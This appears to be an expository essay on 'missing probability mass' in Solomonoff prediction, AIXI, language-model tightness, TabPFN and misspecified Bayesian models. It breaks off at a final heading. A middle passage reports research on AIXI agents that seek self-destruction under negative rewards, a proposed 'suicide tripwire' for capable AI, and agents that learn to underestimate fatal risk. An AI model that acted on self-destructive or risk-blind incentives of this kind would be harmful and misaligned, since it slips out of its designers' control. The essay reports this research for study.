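Imagine a universal Turing machine that reads a program one bit at a time and prints symbols it cannot later erase. Instead of writing a program, somebody feeds it the results of coin tosses. Solomonoff's prior gives each string of symbols x a weight M(x), which is the probability that the machine's output starts with x. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, writes this as a sum over programs:

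M(x) = sum of 1/2ⁿ over all the programs whose output starts with x, where n is the program's length in bits

A program here ends with the last bit that the machine reads before it finishes printing x. To predict whether the symbol a will come next after x, the agent divides one weight by another:

M(a | x) = M(xa) ÷ M(x)

A toy machine with only four programs shows how this works and where it goes wrong.

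- Program 0 has a weight of 1/2 and prints 0000… for ever.
- Program 10 has a weight of 1/4 and prints 0101… for ever.
- Program 110 has a weight of 1/8 and prints a single 0, then nothing more.
- Program 111 has a weight of 1/8 and prints 1111… for ever.

The four programs' weights add up to one. A first symbol of 0 rules out program 111 and leaves a total weight of 7/8. Only program 0 predicts another 0, so that prediction gets 1/2 ÷ 7/8 = 4/7. Program 10 predicts a 1, which gets 1/4 ÷ 7/8 = 2/7. The two predictions add up to 6/7, and the remaining 1/7 belongs to program 110, which predicts no second symbol.

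An assignment like M is a semimeasure, meaning that the continuations of a string may get less weight in total than the string itself. The difference is the missing mass, which researchers also call the semimeasure loss:

missing mass at x = M(x) − (M(x0) + M(x1))

In the example, the difference is 7/8 − 3/4 = 1/8. On a real universal machine, infinitely many programs eventually stop printing. Hutter explains that some halt, while others run forever without printing anything more.

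### Why nobody can filter out the silent programs

No algorithm can exclude all of these programs, and only these, from the start, because none can decide in general whether a program will ever print another symbol. A program that has printed nothing for a trillion steps might print on the next. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that a universal predictor has to include programs whose probabilities add up to less than one.

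An algorithm can still approximate M(x) from below. It runs more and more programs for longer and longer, and adds a program's weight to its estimate when that program's output starts with x. The estimate never falls and eventually gets as close to M(x) as we like, but we never know how far below M(x) it still is.

Two of Hutter's results imply that if a universal prior can be approximated from below, its probabilities must add up to less than one, whichever machine one chooses. Suppose the four strings of length two had a total weight of exactly one, and the estimates for three of them had reached 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The fourth string's weight could then be at most 0.4. As the estimates rose, this upper limit would close in on the true value, so an algorithm could compute the prior to any precision. But Hutter shows that no computable prior is universal, in the sense of giving every computable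 probability measure at least some fixed share of its weight.

### What normalising costs

Solomonoff's own remedy counts each program for as long as it keeps printing. At every step it divides the weight among the continuations that remain:

normalised M(xa) = normalised M(x) × M(xa) ÷ (M(x0) + M(x1))

After a first 0, the toy machine's predictions become 1/2 ÷ 3/4 = 2/3 for another 0 and 1/3 for a 1.

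Normalising makes the prior harder to approximate. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *On the Computability of AIXI* that the normalised prior is only limit computable, which means that an algorithm can produce estimates that converge to the right value. The estimates may rise and fall on the way, so none can be relied on even as a lower bound. In the example, an algorithm might discover that program 0 prints a second 0 before it discovers what program 10 prints. It would then estimate the normalised probability of another 0 as 1, and later have to lower the estimate to 2/3.

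A predictor that works with the conditional probabilities M(a | x) loses no computability by normalising. Leike and Hutter also show that these unnormalised predictions are already only limit computable, because they too are ratios of two quantities approximated from below. Filtering, which counts only programs with infinite output, would give a prior that is not even limit computable.

Normalising and filtering also give different answers. Without program 110, the toy machine's weights would total 7/8, and a first symbol of 0 would have a probability of 3/4 ÷ 7/8 = 6/7. Solomonoff's normalisation gives it 7/8, because program 110 counts until it stops producing output. Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to redistribute the missing mass, so requiring the probabilities to add up to one does not settle what each should be.

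Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes the missing probability as a problem because the sure-loss and accuracy arguments both seem to forbid it. But probabilities that add up to less than one guarantee a loss only if one of the listed possibilities must happen, and here the sequence might end before the next symbol.

Suppose an agent that uses the toy machine has seen the first 0 and sells two tickets. One pays $1 if the next symbol is 0, the other pays $1 if it is 1, and the agent refunds both if no symbol appears. The tickets should cost 2/3 and 1/3 of a dollar, whether or not the agent thinks the sequence could end. So the agent can use the normalised probabilities for these bets without deciding what the missing mass means, but it does have to decide that for choices that affect whether the sequence continues.

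### AIXI in a perilous environment

Hutter proposed such an agent in 2000. AIXI is an ideal agent, with no limit on its computing power, that extends Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. It interacts with its environment in cycles. In each one it chooses an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that give the probability of each percept, given the actions so far, and it combines them into a weighted sum:

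probability of the percepts, given the actions = sum over all environments ν of w(ν) × ν's probability for those percepts

The weight w(ν) is 1/2ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. AIXI then follows the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight. No algorithm can do this. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI is not even limit computable, although a version that only has to come within a chosen margin of the best policy is limit computable.

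Environments, like predictors, can stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter want to let AIXI pursue goals other than reward, which they think could be useful for AI alignment, so they have to say how good each possible history is, including those that break off.

They illustrate the difficulty with a "perilous" environment. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a 1/2 probability that the environment sends no percept and the interaction ends. Rewards are multiplied by 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. An agent that always chooses action 1 therefore gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The value of always choosing action 2 depends on how one interprets the missing probability.

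If the interaction really ends, the agent keeps what it has earned and gets nothing more. Its chance of receiving the first reward is 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on, so always taking the risk is worth

2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

It should therefore play safe.

Alternatively, the hypothesis may not predict anything about what follows. Wyeth and Hutter represent this ignorance by a set of probability measures, called a credal set. It contains every measure that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. On the toy machine, the probability of a second 0 could then be anything from 4/7 to 5/7, depending on how much of the missing 1/7 goes to it. Every measure in the set adds up to one, and the agent expresses its ignorance by not choosing between them.

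Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral to turn a credal set into a single value. For each level b from 0 upwards, the integral takes the weight that the semimeasure gives to a total reward of at least b, and it adds up these weights. If rewards can be negative, it needs an extra term. The result equals the expected reward under the worst measure in the credal set.

In the perilous environment, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. The worst that can follow a silence is therefore a reward of 1 in every cycle, and the agent is sure of a total of at least 1. If it survives the first risk, it is sure of at least 1.5. Surviving the second raises this to 1.75, and so on. The probabilities of getting this far are 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which gives

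1 + (1/2 × 0.5) + (1/4 × 0.25) + (1/8 × 0.125) + … = 4/3

On this reading, the agent should take the risk even though it assumes the worst.

If the missing probability mass is only a defect in the hypothesis, the agent removes it by normalising. The environment then always sends the next percept, so the risky policy yields 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2, twice as much as playing safe.

Leike and Hutter point out that an older definition of AIXI's value counts rewards only in histories that continue for ever. An agent that always takes the risk has no chance of surviving for ever, so its policy is worth 0 under this definition. They recommend the definition that gives 2/3, partly because it makes a near-optimal agent easier to approximate.

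### Choosing between the readings

Treating the missing mass as the probability of a real ending makes the probabilities add up to one. Wyeth and Hutter prove that every semimeasure of this kind corresponds to exactly one probability measure over finite and infinite sequences, in which the probability of ending after x is the missing mass at x. The toy machine gives the sequence "0, then nothing" a probability of 1/8, which brings its total to one. On this reading, the agent was normalised all along, and the shortfall appeared only because the list of possibilities left out the finite sequences. But Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing mass tends to coincide with a chance of death. A program may stop producing output because it is stuck in an endless loop that has nothing to do with the agent's survival.

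The worst-case calculation has a different weakness, which is that its result depends on which rewards are possible. If 0 is also a possible reward, the worst that can follow a silence is a reward of 0 forever. The risky policy is then worth 2/3 again, even if the perilous environment never gives a reward of 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral agrees with the standard value whenever no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward. They also admit that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. An optimist with the same credal set could assume a reward of 2 in every cycle and value the policy at 2. The main advantage they find for the Choquet integral is technical, because one can approximate its values from below for a wide class of goals.

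Normalising seems natural for someone who knows that the data will continue, such as a forecaster with a working weather station. It is dangerous in an environment that can destroy the agent, because it leaves the chance of destruction out of the calculation.

Researchers still handle the missing mass in different ways. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) extend AIXI to agents that predict their own actions and one another's. To make these predictions consistent, the agents consult a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult it. The existing kind of oracle assigns the missing mass arbitrarily to the outputs 0 and 1. On the toy machine, it could raise the probability of a second 0 from 4/7 to 5/7, although no program predicts the extra 1/7. Meulemans and colleagues dislike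 this because the effect on predictions is unrelated to the programs' simplicity. Their own oracle leaves the missing mass out of the predictions, but limits how often a program can consult the oracle.

### An agent that cannot learn that it may die

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. An agent that receives no percept cannot act again, because its policy needs a percept to respond to. They prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where its reward is always 0.

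Whether the agent seeks or avoids death therefore depends on the numbers its designers assign to rewards. Subtracting 3 from every reward in the perilous environment changes the reward for the safe action to −2 and for the risky one to −1. Subtracting a constant from every reward usually changes no choices, but here the reward for death stays at 0, which is now better than staying alive. Playing safe is worth −2 and always taking the risk is worth −1/3, so the agent takes the risk. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent which knows its environment and gets only negative rewards will choose certain death whenever it can. The problem does not arise if the agent normalises, or if it uses the worst case over the credal set, because the subtraction then lowers the value of both policies by 3.

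They suggest that designers could use this as a tripwire. Once an AI system with negative rewards became capable of destroying itself, it would have a reason to do so instead of improving itself further. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

AIXI does not know its environment, so it has to estimate the danger from experience. Martin and colleagues prove that on the sequence of events it observes, its estimate of the chance of dying in the next cycle goes to zero, whatever the true risk. The proof compares the true environment with its normalised version, which is the same except that the agent always survives. Each time the agent survives a 1/2 chance of dying, Bayes' rule doubles the odds in favour of the safe version. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the dangerous version, and the agent cannot learn from its own death.

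If the safe version takes 20 more bits to describe, it starts out about a million times less likely, and 20 such escapes make the two equally likely. Watching other agents die would not help, because the safe version predicts their deaths too. With a constant risk of 1/2, an agent has no chance of living long enough to reach the theorem's limit, but each cycle it survives still shifts its odds in the wrong direction, toward the safe version.

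In the perilous environment, this can change what the agent does. Suppose it has a credence of 1/5 in the safe version and 4/5 in the dangerous one. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 1/5 × 2 + 4/5 × 2/3 ≈ 0.93, so the agent avoids it. If a malfunction makes the agent choose action 2 once and it survives, its credence in the safe version rises to 1/3. Always choosing action 2 is now worth 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 1.11, so the agent will keep choosing it until the agent dies.

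The theorem covers only the actions that the agent takes. Martin and colleagues imagine an environment where one action is always safe and another amounts to jumping off a cliff. If AIXI never jumps, its experience fits a world where jumping is deadly and one where it is safe equally well, so it may keep believing that a jump would kill it.

### A limit on the total error

Solomonoff's prior can also be justified without bets, because the agent's total error has a limit. Suppose a 20-bit program prints the true sequence, so that its weight is 1/2²⁰. The weight that M gives to the data so far is the product of the probabilities it gave to each symbol. This product can never fall below 1/2²⁰, because the 20-bit program always contributes that much. So the agent can give the true next symbol a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times, even if the sequence never ends.

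Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives a more general limit. The agent's shortfall at each step is one minus the probability it gave to the symbol that appeared. If w is the prior weight of the true environment, and that environment involves no chance, then

total of all the shortfalls ≤ ln(1/w)

For a weight of 1/2²⁰, the limit is about 13.9. The missing mass is part of each shortfall, so its total is also limited, and it must approach zero if the sequence continues. Normalising can only raise the probability of the true symbol, so the limit still holds.

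Solomonoff showed that, for a sequence of 0s and 1s generated partly by chance, the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities of a 0 have an expected total of at most 1/2 × ln 2 × K plus a constant, where K is the environment's complexity in bits. For 20 bits, this limit is about 6.9 plus the constant.

Hutter shows that decisions based on the predictions are nearly as good as the best possible ones. Suppose an agent can lose up to one unit on each wrong prediction, and one that knew the true probabilities would lose 10,000 units in the long run. An agent that gave the true environment a prior weight of 1/2²⁰ would lose at most about 11,080.

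The limit applies to each environment separately, so these results do not assume that the true environment was drawn from the prior. The weight of one in a million determines how much evidence the agent needs before it predicts well. It is not the chance that such a world exists or an amount of reality fluid. The agent's weights must have a finite total, because w is the true environment's share of that total. The argument therefore supports a prior that is normalisable in the agent's own uncertainty, without requiring any world measure.

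The argument does require the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses (realisability). Leike and Hutter consider this a weak assumption because the class of hypotheses is so large, although it excludes Matolcsi's aliens with their uncomputable device. The argument also gives little reason to prefer Solomonoff's prior over others, since any prior that gives the truth some weight has a similar limit on its errors. A weight of one in a billion only raises the limit from 13.9 to 20.7. The limit also doesn't determine when the errors happen, so they could all come in the first few predictions, which may be the ones that matter.

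### Neth's dilemma

Dai and Matolcsi both complained that Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of machine. Neth gives the example of a sequence that starts with ten 0s. In an ordinary programming language, the program "keep printing 0" is shorter than "print ten 0s, then keep printing 1". Neth calls a machine "gruesome" if it is designed to make the second program shorter, and an agent using such a machine will expect a 1 next.

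The usual reply is that enough evidence outweighs the difference between the machines. This relies on a translator that lets each machine run the other's programs. If the translator is 100 bits long, switching machines raises the limit on the total shortfall by at most about 69. With enough data, the predictions almost certainly converge.

Another complaint is that nobody can compute the prior. Defenders reply that people can use a computable approximation, for example by considering only programs that print the data within a fixed time. Neth argues that this reply does not work together with the reply to the earlier complaint.

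The reason is an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable prior, one can construct a sequence that defeats it by computing the prior's prediction at each step and writing the other symbol. Consider a simple predictor that adds one to the number of 0s and of 1s seen so far, and uses the resulting proportions as probabilities. If the sequence starts with 0, this predictor gives a 1 a probability of 1/3, so the next symbol is 1. The two symbols are now equally probable, and Putnam's construction breaks ties by writing a 0. The result is 010101…, an obvious pattern that this predictor can never learn. Adding a hypothesis for alternating symbols fixes this case, but some other computable sequence will defeat the improved predictor.

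Every computable approximation gives a probability of zero to some computable sequence, and different approximations can exclude different sequences. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior excludes something that a second prior allows, the second must give some probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they receive the same evidence. One could require all approximations to exclude the same sequences, but that would be a substantive assumption about the world, and Solomonoff's method was supposed to assume only computability. So the agent can have guaranteed convergence only with a prior it cannot compute.

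Neth assumes that the approximation's probabilities add up to one, but dropping this assumption does not help, because Hutter's result about universal priors also covers computable semimeasures. Someone might instead say that the uncomputable prior is their real prior and that the approximation only helps them report it. Neth doubts that any physical agent, human or artificial, could have such a prior.

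The dilemma is a serious problem for the claim that Solomonoff's prior is objective, but less of a problem for someone who only wants to predict well. A computable mixture of a million programs still has a bounded total error if one of them is true, though it guarantees nothing about the sequences it leaves out.

### Language models that might never stop

Large language models also predict one symbol at a time. Researchers usually define a language model as a probability distribution over finite texts, but the probabilities of those texts can add up to less than one because the model may give some probability to texts that never end. Solomonoff's method is about infinite sequences, so its missing probability goes to sequences that end.

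At each step, the model divides a probability of one among the possible next symbols and a marker that ends the text. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, show that the probabilities of all finite texts can still add up to less than one. In one of their examples, the model writes an "a" with probability 0.7, stops with probability 0.1, and writes a "b" with the remaining 0.2. After an "a" the same probabilities apply, but after a "b" it can only write more b's. The finite texts are therefore the empty text, "a", "aa" and so on, with a total probability of

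0.1 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + …) = 0.1 ÷ 0.3 = 1/3

The other 2/3 goes to texts that end in an infinite run of b's. If the list of possibilities includes infinite texts, the total is one. Du and colleagues call a distribution over finite and infinite texts a sequence model, and reserve "language model" for one that puts all its probability on finite texts. They call a model tight if it stops with probability 1.

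A positive chance of stopping at every step is not enough to make a model tight. In another example, the probability of stopping after t symbols is 1/(eᵗ + 1), which is 50% at the start, 27% after one symbol and 12% after two. It shrinks so fast that the finite texts have a total probability of only about 0.702. If the chance of stopping is instead 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the chance of the text continuing after n steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … = 1/(n + 1). This falls to zero, so the model is tight, although the average length of its texts is infinite. More generally, *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) shows that a model is tight if its chance of stopping stays above a bound that depends only on the text's length, and these bounds have an infinite sum.

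Du and colleagues prove that models based on the transformer, the design behind most current large language models, are always tight. Roughly, the numbers inside a transformer stay within fixed bounds, which keeps the probability of stopping at each symbol above some positive minimum. If that minimum were one in a million, the chance of continuing past ten million symbols would be at most about 0.005%. Recurrent networks, an older design, are also tight if their internal numbers stay within bounds. The proof covers the model's own probabilities, but software that discards unlikely symbols when generating text could also discard the end marker.

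The condition still matters to people who use these probabilities. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026), which concerns the link between a word's improbability and the effort of reading it, warns that arbitrary next-symbol probabilities need not define a distribution over finite texts. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) includes stopping with probability 1 in its definition of a language model. *BEAVER* (2025), which describes a tool for verifying language models, needs the same assumption to prove that the probabilities of all complete responses add up to one. Forcing every response to end by a maximum length guarantees this for any model.

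## A neural network trained on invented data, and hypotheses that leave out the truth

TabPFN is a neural network that fills in missing entries in tables of data. Its prior is written as an ordinary computer program, whereas Solomonoff's prior cannot be computed. The program generates artificial tables, and the network learns by predicting entries hidden from it. Nobody claims that the tables kept by hospitals and banks came from this program, so a real table may fit none of the hypotheses behind the prior. An agent's credences can still add up to one in that case, which raises the question of what use a normalised prior is when every hypothesis is false.

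### Learning Bayesian prediction from examples

Suppose a hospital has a table with one row per patient. The columns give age, blood pressure and so on, and the last one records whether the patient later had a stroke. For new patients the last entry is missing. A Bayesian would give a prior weight to every process that might have produced the table, update the weights on the complete rows, and average the predictions of all the processes. This is usually too much to calculate. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, train a network to approximate the result instead:

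1. Draw a process from the prior and use it to generate a table.
2. Hide some entries in one column and give the network the rest.
3. Let the network output probabilities for each hidden entry.
4. Charge a penalty of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the correct entry, and adjust the network slightly to reduce the penalty.
5. Repeat with a new table, millions of times.

After training, the network no longer changes. A user gives it a real table and gets predictions in a single pass.

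The box with a fair coin and a two-headed coin shows why this works. Each "table" is now two tosses of a coin drawn from the box, with the second toss hidden. In 1,200 draws, about 600 coins are two-headed and 600 are fair. The first toss lands heads for all 600 two-headed coins and about 300 of the fair ones. Of these 900 coins, about 750 land heads again, which is 5/6. A network that sees heads and gives a probability of q to another heads therefore pays an average penalty of

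−(5/6 × ln q) − (1/6 × ln(1 − q))

This is lowest, at 0.451, when q is 5/6, compared with 0.693 when q is 1/2 and 0.542 when q is 0.95. Bayes' rule also gives 5/6, because after one heads the agent has a credence of 2/3 in the two-headed coin, and 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network, because the frequencies in its training data already reflect the prior.

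Müller and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The average penalty equals a constant plus the average distance between the network's predictions and the exact Bayesian ones, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions. The exact Bayesian predictor therefore has the lowest possible average penalty, although training might not find it. In one test, the prior was a family of smooth random curves for which the exact answer is known, and the network's predictions were nearly indistinguishable from it.

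The method requires a normalised prior because the program has to draw samples from it, and a program can't draw a number from a flat prior over the whole number line. During training, the prior's weights are also the actual frequencies of the processes that generate the network's tables. Yudkowsky wondered whether reality could be in this situation. For the network, the situation ends when somebody gives it a real table.

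### The prior and the results

*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents the version that made TabPFN well known. To invent each training table, a program chooses the table's size and draws a random diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects. It feeds random numbers into the diagram's starting points and passes them along the arrows. Along the way, small neural networks and decision trees transform the numbers, some steps turn them into categories, and the program adds noise. Some points in the diagram become the table's columns, and one becomes the column to predict. The program also deletes entries at random so that TabPFN learns to handle missing data. Training used about 130 million such tables and took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards.

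Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on real tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They scaled the scores so that the best method on each table got 1 and the worst got 0. On 29 tables that required predicting a category, TabPFN averaged 0.939 with default settings, against 0.752 for CatBoost, the strongest rival with default settings. After up to four hours of tuning for each method, the scores were 0.952 and 0.822. On 28 tables that required predicting a number, the default scores were 0.923 and 0.872. TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds to predict categories. The scaling can make small differences look large. If all the methods scored between 0.90 and 0.92 on a table, a gap of 0.19 on this scale would be a difference of about 0.004.

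The training tables had at most 2,048 complete rows and 160 columns, and some of the test tables were larger than any the prior could produce. The proof that the network approximates Bayesian prediction does not cover these larger tables, but the network still did well on them.

The latest version, described in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) by its developer, Prior Labs, accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 columns. Prior Labs reports that this version ranked first on seven collections of test data. On one of them, TabArena, its strongest variant beat the best rival network of the same general type on 57% of the data splits, and the best method of any other type on 96%. These are the company's own results, and it keeps the details of that variant secret.

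### Data unlike the prior

Standard tests split one table at random into training rows and rows to predict. In practice, a hospital may want predictions for patients at another hospital, and a bank may want to detect fraud in next month's transactions. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 methods on 142 real data sets that include such cases. Networks like TabPFN did best on small tables with random splits. Older methods did better on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on grouped data, where the rows to predict come from a group, such as a hospital or country, that is missing from the training rows.

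The result for large tables is partly an artefact. TabPFN-2.6, the version in this comparison, was not designed for tables with more than 100,000 training rows, so nobody ran it on them. The benchmark filled in the missing scores with those of a simple older method, a random forest with default settings. Those scores are little evidence of how badly the network would have predicted. Prior Labs adds that the tables that test predictions about later dates, and to a lesser extent the grouped tables, also tend to be large, which makes the causes hard to separate.

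For TabPFN-3.5, the company changed the prior to produce more realistic grouped tables, more tables with many columns, and more columns with very many categories. It ranks first overall on the same benchmark, but tuned conventional neural networks still do best on grouped data, large tables and predictions about later dates. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, it matches the best rivals on grouped data and later dates. The company also quadrupled the size of the network and changed how it encodes the entries, so the improvement may not be due to the prior alone. Strong benchmark results also don't always carry over to a particular field. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* gives an example from medicine.

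Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, divide such a network's errors into three parts:

- Even an exact Bayesian with the right prior makes some errors, because a table has a limited number of rows.
- The network only approximates Bayesian prediction from its prior.
- The prior differs from the mix of tasks that users bring.

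They measured the second part by comparing a network with a long calculation that closely approximates the exact Bayesian answer. The network was only slightly worse, mainly on table sizes that were rare in training. Separately trained networks still disagreed somewhat, even when they were larger or had seen more data, and averaging their predictions helped.

The third part is harder to measure. Reweighting the hypotheses would fix some of the mismatch, but the prior may also give some real tasks a probability of zero, and reweighting cannot help with those. For such tasks, the network has no Bayesian answer to approximate. It may still generalise well, as it did with large tables in 2025, but its training does not ensure this. Hülskamp and colleagues say that measuring how much these mismatches matter is still an open problem.

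### What justifies the prior

Hollmann and colleagues chose the ranges of their prior to cover the situations they expected in real data. They then tried many settings at random and kept those that scored best on real development tables, which did not overlap with the test tables. So the prior is justified by the good predictions it leads to. This justification relies on future tables being similar enough to the development tables, but it does not require that any real table came from the prior.

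Other choices fit this attitude. By default, the 2025 network's probabilities are sharpened slightly before the user sees them, so that 0.80 for one of two categories becomes about 0.82. Someone who regarded the prior as their real opinion would do this only to correct for imperfect training. Further training on real tables improved the results of the earlier version in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), and such training also moves the network away from the prior its designers wrote.

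*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the numbers users see depend on the prior. When a perfectly trained network gives a stroke a probability of 0.9, the hidden entry would be "stroke" in about 90% of invented tables with the same visible entries. Checking whether 90% of such patients really have strokes requires real data. The network's probabilities add up to one whether or not the real proportion is 90%.

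Hülskamp and colleagues show that predictions would be best on average if the prior matched the frequencies of the tasks users actually bring. These frequencies are a kind of weighting in the world, and they have a finite total because users bring finitely many tables. But they describe how people use the network, not how real anything is, and the designers don't need to match them exactly. A moderately wrong weight matters little if the table has enough rows, but no number of rows can raise a weight of zero. Solomonoff's limit on total error also doesn't apply when the truth has zero weight, because the limit depends on that weight.

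### Certainty about a false hypothesis

If the truth is missing from an agent's hypotheses, the learning problem is not realisable, and researchers call the agent's model misspecified. Normalisation can hide the misspecification. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 50% of the time or 60% of the time. The coin actually lands heads 90% of the time, and 100 tosses produce 90 heads. If the agent started with a credence of 1/2 in each hypothesis, it now favours 60% by about 1.4 million to one.

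The agent's credences add up to one throughout, because Bayes' rule divides by the sum of the products however small that sum is. The division discards the fact that the winning hypothesis gave these tosses a probability about 6.7 billion times lower than the true one would have. The agent cannot detect this from the size of the sum without something to compare it with, because even the true hypothesis gives this exact sequence of heads and tails a probability of only about one in 130 trillion. A bookmaker cannot expose the fault with a sure-loss argument either, because that argument depends on one of the hypotheses being true.

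### Two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, gave a well-known example of normalisation going wrong in 1979. Two doctors examine the same patient. One gives meningitis a weight of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The other gives concussion 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. Dempster's rule, a method for combining independent pieces of evidence, multiplies each weight from the first doctor by each weight from the second:

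| | Concussion (0.99) | Tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis (0.99) | 0.9801, contradictory | 0.0099, contradictory |
| Tumour (0.01) | 0.0099, contradictory | 0.0001, tumour |

If the patient has only one illness, three of the four combinations are impossible. Dempster's rule discards them and divides the remaining weight by the new total. This gives the tumour a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.0001 = 1, which makes it certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

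Philippe Smets proposed leaving out the division. The tumour then keeps its weight of 0.0001, and the other 0.9999 goes to the contradiction. Smets suggested that a large weight there can mean that the patient has none of the listed illnesses. It could also mean that one of the doctors is unreliable, and the agent can't tell which from the number alone. In Smets's theory, an agent that has to bet on the listed illnesses must still normalise by dividing by the weight that is left, so the tumour again gets a probability of 1. The 0.9999 is useful as a warning to extend the list or question the doctors before betting.

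Defenders of Dempster's rule can answer that its result is correct if we take the doctors literally. The first has completely ruled out concussion and the second has completely ruled out meningitis, so only a tumour is left. If each doctor had instead moved a weight of 0.001 from their favoured illness to the one they ruled out, the normalised rule would give the tumour about 5% and the other two illnesses about 48% each. This is a good reply for illnesses that at least one doctor has thought of, but not for those that neither has.

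### A hypothesis for everything else

In *New theory about old evidence*, Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn (2016) add to the agent's list a catch-all hypothesis that none of the other hypotheses is true. The complete list must then contain exactly one true hypothesis, so the premise of the sure-loss argument holds.

Suppose a doctor gives meningitis a credence of 0.6, concussion 0.3 and the catch-all 0.1. A colleague then suggests a tumour, which the doctor had not considered. Wenmackers and Romeijn take the credence for a new hypothesis out of the catch-all and keep the ratios between the old hypotheses. The tumour might get 0.04, which leaves 0.06 for the catch-all, and meningitis is still twice as likely as concussion. The doctor could not make this change by Bayes' rule alone, because she has no new evidence about the patient. Her existing evidence can then support the new hypothesis.

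Bayes' rule needs the probability of the evidence under every hypothesis, but the catch-all hypothesis, "something else is true", does not give the evidence any particular probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore represent the catch-all by a set of probability assignments, much as a credal set represents ignorance about missing mass. In one version of their proposal, the unknown quantities stay in the formulas, so the agent can calculate how the evidence changes the probability of meningitis relative to that of concussion, but not how likely either is overall. In another, the agent reports only credences that assume one of the listed hypotheses is true. These are normalised, but an agent that forgot the assumption would again be treating the listed hypotheses as the only possibilities.

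An agent can avoid this by giving the catch-all definite predictions. In the coin example, it could give a credence of one in a thousand to the hypothesis that the coin has some other bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, it would favour this hypothesis over a bias of 60% by about a million to one. But this catch-all is only one more specific hypothesis, and it would also be false if the coin's behaviour depended on the weather.

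### When more data makes things worse

A false model can be harmful even when one of its hypotheses is nearly right, as Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen (2017) show in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It*. In an introductory example, they generated 100 data points, tossing a fair coin for each. If the coin landed heads, they drew a random x and set y to zero plus noise, and if it landed tails, they placed the point at exactly (0, 0). The best curve is therefore the flat line y = 0.

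The Bayesian model contained that line, along with more complicated curves, and its prior did not favour the complicated ones. Its only error was the assumption that the noise is the same everywhere, when about 50 of the points had none. Although these easy points lie on the right line, the model settled on a curve that wiggles to follow the noise in the other points, so it predicted badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen left out the easy points, which made the model correct, the same method worked well. In their larger experiments, more data at first moved the credence to worse and more complicated hypotheses.

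This happens because Bayes' rule favours the average of the hypotheses, which can predict well even when each hypothesis predicts badly. For example, if one hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their equal mixture gives 0.5, which is correct for a fair coin. This cannot mislead the agent for long if the true hypothesis is on the list, because no mixture predicts better than the truth in the long run. But without the true hypothesis, a mixture of bad hypotheses can predict better than the best single one.

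Their remedy is to make each observation count for less, using an exponent η between 0 and 1:

new credence in H is proportional to prior credence in H × (probability of the evidence if H is true)^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule. In the example, their method chose an η of about 0.4, so evidence that would normally favour one hypothesis by 1,000 to 1 favours it by only about 16 to 1. To choose η, the method goes through the data in order and tests how well each value would have predicted the next point. It scores the hypotheses individually and then averages the scores, so bad hypotheses don't score well just because the average of their predictions is good. With this η, the predictions were good again.

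The agent's credences still add up to one after each update, but it no longer follows Bayes' rule. After the evidence arrives, it will therefore price some bets differently from how it priced them in advance, conditional on that evidence. A bookmaker who knows this can guarantee that the agent loses money, as in Dubins's example. Grünwald and van Ommen's results suggest that this risk may be worth accepting, since the agent that obeys Bayes' rule avoids the sure loss but predicts worse.

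### Hypotheses that claim less

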